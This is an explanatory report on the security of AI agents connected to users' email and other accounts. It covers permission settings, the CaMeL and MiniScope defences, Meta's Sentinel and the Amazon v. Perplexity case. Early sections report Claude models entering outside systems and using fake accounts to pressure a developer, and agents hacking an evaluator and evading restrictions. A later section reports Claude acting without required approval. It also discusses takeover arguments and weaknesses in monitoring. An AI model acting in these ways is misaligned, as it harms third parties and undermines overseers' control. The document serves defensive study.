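Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Claude's test instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

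In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code.

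It would be a mistake to apply the rate of nine in 43, about a fifth, to everyday agents, because the testers had given the model a hacking task, switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models, and connected no personal accounts. In all these cases the model was pursuing a task that people had set, by means they hadn't allowed, rather than a project of its own, but that doesn't lessen the effect on the developer who received the messages.

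Newer models behaved better in this test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. If training made the difference, the improvement should carry over to a person's real inbox, but if awareness did, it may not, since most of what an agent sees there won't look like a test.

### The argument about a misaligned AI

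A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) set out the most pessimistic view in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the danger. They argue that AI can go far beyond human ability, that such an AI would very likely pursue goals, and that these goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect the result to be human extinction.

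A misaligned model that ran people's agents would already have valid permission to use their accounts, so it could start with real names, established contacts and some money. This weakens the objection that software on a server can't do much without first breaking into accounts and computers, which is difficult and likely to set off alarms.

This conclusion is an inference from claims by different authors. Bensinger and colleagues make a general case about AI that surpasses humans, while Shea-Blymyer and the Frontier Model Forum are mainly concerned with attackers and mistakes. The inference is reasonable, but there is no recorded case of a model using people's connected accounts in this way.

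The argument is also less general than it first appears. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post written a year after the book of that name, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated over the summer to obtain resources and internet access, and then hacked other companies. An AI that can break into most systems gains little from being given Gmail tokens, and a very weak one can't do much with them. Granted access therefore matters most for AIs in between, which could use an account to cause serious harm but couldn't reliably break into one. It lowers the level of ability at which a misaligned model becomes dangerous, though by how much is unknown.

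### Scattered grants, logs and off switches

Each user has their own tokens and scopes, and a copy of a model working for one user normally can't use another user's token. Many copies would therefore have to act together to have any large effect.

Copies of a model have already worked together in tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Agents that serve separate customers have fewer opportunities to find each other, but copies of one model could cause widespread harm without communicating if training gave them all the same bad tendency. As adoption grows, more accounts depend on the same few models, so separate grants of access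 offer less protection than their number suggests.

Users can also revoke a grant, provided they notice a problem and care enough to act. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack on Shambaugh and still left the agent on. Cancelling tokens in bulk, as Salesloft and Salesforce did to cut off Drift, is more dependable because one decision covers every user. But that decision gets harder as agents become more useful. Losing Drift, a sales chatbot, annoyed some sales teams. Cutting off agents' access to every ChatGPT user's mail and files would disrupt a lot of ordinary work, so the people in charge would want to be very sure before they did it.

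Services log what happens in an account and can block suspicious activity, and AI companies keep transcripts of what their models did. Anthropic's search for incidents shows that these records are useful but can be slow to reveal a problem. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. That search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

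This search is decent evidence that those records contained nothing much worse. But Anthropic had complete transcripts of its own tests, whereas Gmail receives only a series of valid requests. Using Claude as the reviewer makes sense at this scale, but the review is least reliable if Claude itself can't be trusted, which is the possibility at issue here.

A provider can halt a model that runs in its own cloud, which would stop every agent that depends on it. Companies have shown some willingness to slow down for safety. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the summer's incidents, although slowing training is easier than switching off a product that customers rely on. No company can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K2.5, which Shapira and colleagues used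 for some of their agents. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. They reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic and want society to build defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks. They point out that this year's misbehaving agents came to light while they were bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm, and that the public still reacted fiercely. If that pattern continues, people will get warnings in time to act.

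One weakness of this pattern is that people can study only the incidents that somebody noticed. It also depends on agents remaining bad at concealment, and many safety researchers expect them to get better at it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect control methods, which restrict what an agent can do even if it is misaligned, to keep up with agents' abilities only if companies invest in those methods. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

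### METR's October review

The models' limitations may currently protect people more than any of these safeguards. In February, Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their OpenClaw agents used the scheduling features that would have let them work unprompted. The agents kept asking for detailed instructions even after the researchers told them to act autonomously, and they needed a lot of human help to set up their email accounts. Within about half a year, Mythos 5 was using fake accounts against a real developer. The two setups were too different for this to measure progress, but it suggests that such limitations don't last long.

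Anthropic's risk report in August rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

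METR's reviewers were much more critical of the reasoning behind the rating. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

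Agreement that the risk was low is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is weak evidence about later ones, because limited capability is the one protection that AI companies are working to remove. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Past experience is also weaker evidence than it was. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of the model had entered an outside system in January.

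A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster AI research does not directly involve email or payments, but it could shorten the time for which "limited capabilities" remains true. Cotra goes further and argues that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because there are no settled methods for measuring it.

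Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a related reason for temporary comfort. Today's agents can do many things, but not reliably, and an AI takeover would require a great deal of reliability. Skorburg doesn't expect this gap to last. The same unreliability leads agents to delete inboxes and invite strangers to their users' homes, so customers want companies to fix it. A more reliable agent is safer in most respects, but if its aims were wrong, it would pursue those more reliably too.

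METR's verdict covers only catastrophes, so it doesn't rule out large numbers of leaked mailboxes or emptied wallets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through use outside the company than through use inside it. This is plausible, because a model used inside an AI lab may have access to the code and computers that produce its successors, and these matter more than a personal account. But the report rates catastrophic harm from internal use as "likely to be mitigated" and harm from external use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". External use is growing quickly, and each newly connected account adds to the risk that Anthropic is less confident it has mitigated.

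## Technical limits on connected agents

Several safeguards can stop an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Some apply a fixed check that gives the same answer every time. The Frontier Model Forum calls these controls deterministic and sees particular value in placing them outside the model's reasoning, where deceptive text can't override them. Other safeguards rely on the judgement of a model or a person, which can take the circumstances into account but can also be wrong about them.

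### One email, six layers

Suppose a user's mailbox contains last year's tax return. On Monday the user asks their agent to send it to a new accountant. On Friday a stranger uses an email to trick the agent into sending them the return. Both times, the agent proposes to send the same file to an address it has never written to.

| Layer | Email to the accountant | Email to the stranger | What can still go wrong |
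|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only scope | Blocked | Blocked | The agent leaks what it has read by another route |
| List of approved recipients | Blocked until the user adds the address | Blocked | An attacker uses an approved contact's account |
| Reviewing model | Probably allowed | Probably blocked | The attacker's text misleads the reviewer too |
| Approval prompt | Allowed if the user agrees | Blocked if the user reads the prompt | The user approves out of habit |
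| Isolated machine | Allowed | Allowed | The agent misuses an account it is connected to |
| Gmail's own checks | Allowed | Allowed | A harmful request looks like ordinary mail |

A read-only scope is the simplest form of least privilege. It is a minor inconvenience for someone who sends a few documents a year, since attaching a file by hand takes a minute. But an agent that answers forty emails a day needs permission to send, so its user has to rely on the other layers for protection.

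Ordinary software can enforce a fixed list of approved recipients. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes a similar control for company accounts, where administrators can restrict the values that an app's actions accept. The person who builds an agent can add restrictions for that agent alone. A company could use such a rule to keep an agent's mail within the company's domain, even if an incoming email instructed the agent to send mail elsewhere.

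The reviewing model is the only automatic layer here that can tell the two emails apart, because it can check whether the user asked for the file to go to that address. It may need to read the stranger's message to judge this, but the message may also deceive it. Reviewing models also make mistakes when there is no attacker, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code.

An approval prompt lets the user check an action before the agent takes it. If an agent is about to send a file to a supposed new accountant, for example, the user knows whether they have one. This check works only if the prompt shows the file and the recipient's full address, and if the user hasn't stopped reading prompts. OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval by default before any action that changes something, although the people who build the agents can alter this setting.

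Isolation does not stop either email, because the user has deliberately connected the agent to the mail account. But an agent on a separate machine can't pick up files from the user's laptop, and network rules can stop it uploading the tax return to an unknown website. The Frontier Model Forum also describes systems that prevent agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, which blocks addresses an attacker has made up to carry stolen data. Some developers offer a logged-out browsing mode, which lets the agent look things up without access to any account.

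Combining layers of protection helps, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. In a hypothetical case, a reviewing model misses one harmful email in ten, and the user would approve half of all harmful emails. If the two mistakes were unrelated, one harmful email in twenty would be sent. But an email that fools the model will often fool the user too, so the real figure would probably be higher. A fixed list of allowed recipients fails for different reasons, so it is better to combine it with either the model or user approval than to combine those two.

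### Muse's Sentinel

Meta's Muse combines several of these layers. Each user's virtual machine runs Muse and, separately, a program called Sentinel. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that when Muse tries to send an email, Sentinel checks for a policy that already authorises the action. If there is none, it sends the user a notification requesting approval. Axios reports that Sentinel can also block an action outright.

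Unlike Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, Muse doesn't have to retain an instruction to ask for approval, because Sentinel requests it from the user directly. Even if Muse lost all its instructions, Sentinel would still hold back an email that no policy covered.

The policies are the weak point. Matt Robb's "always allow" permission for Facebook Marketplace was presumably one of them, which would explain why Sentinel didn't stop the message containing his home address. Such a policy also can't be used to check whether a message is true. Meta's executives told Axios that they didn't want to ask about every small action, because people would start approving reflexively. Muse therefore asks for approval before more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. This is a sensible compromise, but one broad approval can switch off many later checks.

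Meta also calls Sentinel an "agent" without explaining how much of its work a language model does. The result is predictable if ordinary code matches each action to a policy, but if a model decides whether the tax return counts as "routine paperwork", an attacker can try to influence that decision.

Muse can use passwords without seeing them. In designs of this kind, the model typically refers to a password by a placeholder, and software outside the model fills in the real one. A deceptive web page can't get the model to reveal a password that never appears in its input, so this design would have prevented the leak in Okta's pie shop test. The stranger who wants the tax return doesn't need a password, though, because Muse already has access to the mailbox and the stranger only has to get Muse to use that access.

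These protections guard against outsiders and Muse itself, but not against Meta. Meta's policies forbid it from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton, the Meta executive who responded to Robb, told Wired that it technically could. In September the company promised a confidential version for "later this year". That version would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds, and would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.

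Axios reported that Meta was aiming to release the confidential version before the end of 2026. Unless a user's account shows that this version is active, it is safest to assume that Meta can still access the data. Even with it active, encryption wouldn't stop Muse from being tricked into emailing a user's tax return, because Muse has to be able to read the file to work with it.

### Permission settings in ChatGPT and Claude

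ChatGPT and Claude both let users choose when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's options as of about late August. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of Claude's. The two University of Washington researchers tested five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June and repeated some of the Claude tests in July.

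| | ChatGPT, about late August | Claude, May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, allow all actions | Always allow, needs approval, blocked |
| What one choice covers | The account as a whole, one app, or one connected account | One kind of action, such as creating a draft |
| Who decides when to ask | The user's setting, plus OpenAI's view of which actions are risky | The user's setting, but a model sometimes approved actions itself |

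Claude's settings give finer control than ChatGPT's. For example, a user who wants only summaries can allow searching and block sending. ChatGPT's "allow reading" setting is similar, since it makes ChatGPT ask before changing anything, but it is weaker than a block because the user might approve the request.

"Allow low-risk actions" requires the user to trust OpenAI to decide which actions are low risk. OpenAI lists sending an email as an action that may need extra review, so emailing the tax return would probably lead to a prompt or a refusal. OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, so users can turn it on only for an individual app or connected account. None of these settings disconnects an app or cancels its token.

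ChatGPT has changed since the tests. In early summer, it asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. The newer settings allow advance approval, and some prompts now include an "Always allow" button for personal accounts. Users can avoid many interruptions this way, but they can also make Robb's mistake.

In the most troubling result, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though draft creation was set to "Needs approval", and its log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude about it, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model was reviewing actions behind the setting and that only blocking the tool would rule this out.

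Creating the draft did no harm, because the user had asked for it and a draft isn't sent to anyone. But a person who picks "Needs approval" reasonably expects a prompt and may rely on getting one. Anthropic later made automated review the default, which makes the use of a reviewing model more open but doesn't establish whether "Needs approval" now always produces a prompt.

The other products had different gaps in their permission controls. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a folder permission from an existing session. A new session started without the permission, but it still applied when a user reopened the old one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a clearly labelled switch for automated review, off by default, but it applied to every tool at once. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and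 could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT's ordinary mail connection required.

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to make users choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they can't inspect. The newer ChatGPT settings make that choice less stark, but OpenAI's systems still determine which actions are low-risk. The researchers could observe only what the products did, not how they reached their decisions, and both companies change their products often.

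### Twenty-one proposed systems

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to reduce users' effort, for example by accepting rules in everyday language or by predicting them from the task. Eleven state the rules in a formal language that a program can analyse. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically. No system fully achieves all three aims.

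Rules that are easy for users to write tend to be hard for software to enforce. A user can write "Don't send my tax papers to strangers" in a few seconds, but software has to identify which files are tax papers and who counts as a stranger. A language model can translate the sentence into a formal rule, but the rule may not match what the user meant, and most people couldn't check it. Users could write the formal rule themselves, but that would take more effort.

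Two systems come closest to meeting all three aims. AC4A lets people describe a policy in ordinary language or pick from a list, but its designers don't specify a formal system behind it, and the outside tools that enforce the policy may use AI. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but it interrupts the user too often. Michael and Roesner think a system that meets all three aims is technically achievable, because working systems already combine most pairs of them.

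Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which the commercial products mostly do better. Just one, GAAP, treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary, although the provider often has more access to the data than anyone else. None of the designers has proved that the code enforcing the rules works correctly. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because this code is a small part of the agent, and the rest of the agent could then fail more safely.

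The review does not measure how many attacks each design stops, so a system that meets two of the aims may protect people better than one that nearly meets all three. In July 2026, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, including Roesner, released Janus, a framework for experimentally comparing the security and usability of permission designs. Michael and Roesner explain that Janus tests versions built to represent different approaches, rather than the commercial products or other researchers' prototypes. A good score would support an approach, but a company could still implement it badly.

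### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, counters prompt injection by giving the user's request and a stranger's email to separate models. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the tax return to the new accountant, whose address is in Tuesday's email. The agent then works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds Tuesday's email, extracts the address, finds the tax return and sends it to that address.
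2. A special interpreter, the software that executes the program, carries out these steps one at a time.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. It records that the address came from a particular email and that the tax return came from the user's private files.
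5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which might forbid sending private files to an address taken from an email unless the user agrees.

If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward every password-reset message, CaMeL lets only a model without tools read it. The program that the agent follows has already been written and has no forwarding step. The Frontier Model Forum points out that CaMeL enforces its policies while the program runs instead of using AI to detect attacks, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising a cleverly worded message.

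CaMeL can guarantee that an email doesn't add new steps to the plan, but an attacker can still supply false data. If the stranger sends an email on Tuesday posing as the accountant, the second model will extract the stranger's address, and the program will try to send the file there. A strict policy blocks the transfer until the user approves it, so the user has to notice the wrong address. A loose policy allows the transfer without approval. The second model can also return a misleading summary, which may do harm even if the agent takes no further action.

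The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The guarantees seem worth that loss, although they cover only what the policies forbid.

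The loss is probably greater for open-ended tasks. A plan written before the agent reads any mail suits "send this file to that person" but not "deal with whatever my landlord has written", where the right steps depend on the email. Michael and Roesner also observe that CaMeL's policies are the same for everyone and that nobody has yet adapted CaMeL to individual users' permissions. Users may differ, for example, on whether their passport details can go to a small travel company or should never leave the mailbox.

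### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope addresses excessive access by choosing scopes with an integer linear program solver, a standard tool for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices.

In a simplified version, each available scope *s* has a weight *c*ₛ that reflects how much it allows, and *x*ₛ is 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the total weight, Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, on the condition that each action the task requires is covered by at least one chosen scope.

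Suppose the agent has to find the tax return in the mailbox and send it. Each scope scores one point for each of the following abilities it grants: reading mail, sending it, moving it to the bin and permanently deleting it. Gmail's read-only and send scopes score one point each, and the full-mailbox scope scores four. The lowest-scoring solution is read-only plus send, at two points. The scores matter because a solver that only minimised the number of scopes would select the full-mailbox scope, which covers everything in a single grant.

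MiniScope removes the power to delete mail from an agent that doesn't need it. This limits what a deceived agent can do, but doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. MiniScope's solver can choose only from existing scopes, and Gmail has none for a single message, so the agent can still read the entire mailbox. The email to the stranger also needs the same two scopes as the email to the accountant, so the scopes can't allow one and block the other.

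Zhu, Tseng and colleagues designed MiniScope and tested it on artificial tasks based on ten popular applications. It added 1–6% to the time the agents took and chose smaller sets of permissions than a language model did. The delay is small enough for everyday use, but the tests did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

A stricter version of least privilege would grant each permission only when a task needs it and withdraw it as soon as the task ends. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question, because it works poorly for recurring tasks. An agent that updates a calendar from the user's mail every morning would have to ask for permission each time or keep it between runs.

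### Amazon v. Perplexity

An online service can also refuse access to agents. Amazon tried to block the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. The assistant can shop while logged in to a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in its user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites. That identification would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity evaded a technical block within 24 hours.

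In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) argued that agents must identify themselves as agents, so that a service can monitor them and restrict behaviour that endangers customers' data or spoils their shopping. Its complaint cited reports of attackers hijacking Comet, Perplexity's browser, to steal data. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied that customers were only using their own assistant, that their login details stayed on their devices, and that Amazon was more interested in showing them adverts.

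If an agent is labelled, a shop could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, which would protect people from agents that have been tricked or make mistakes. But the shop could also use the label to block any agent that helps customers avoid its adverts. Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant protected its users' choice and its own business, but made the safety check harder.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser's access to customer accounts, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes the judge's finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".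 On this reasoning, a customer's consent isn't enough if the service objects.

The Ninth Circuit reversed this on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser but don't contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges therefore held that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. They also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm weak.

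On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That left the August ruling in place, but it concerned only a temporary order and two anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling rested on how Perplexity's system works, so new evidence about Perplexity's servers could change the outcome.

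The ruling offers less protection to agents that run in the cloud. Cooley warns that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't work through the user's own computer. Muse's browser runs on Meta's machines, so Meta would find it harder to argue that only the customer had accessed Amazon.

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, without waiting for a court ruling, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that those details go into secure storage that Muse can't access, which addresses the concern about the model's access but not the objection that Meta holds them.

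The August ruling doesn't require shops to let agents in, so they can still block agents even where the anti-hacking laws don't apply. Blocking is a crude safeguard because it turns away careful agents as well as hijacked ones. It also gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, since agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block.
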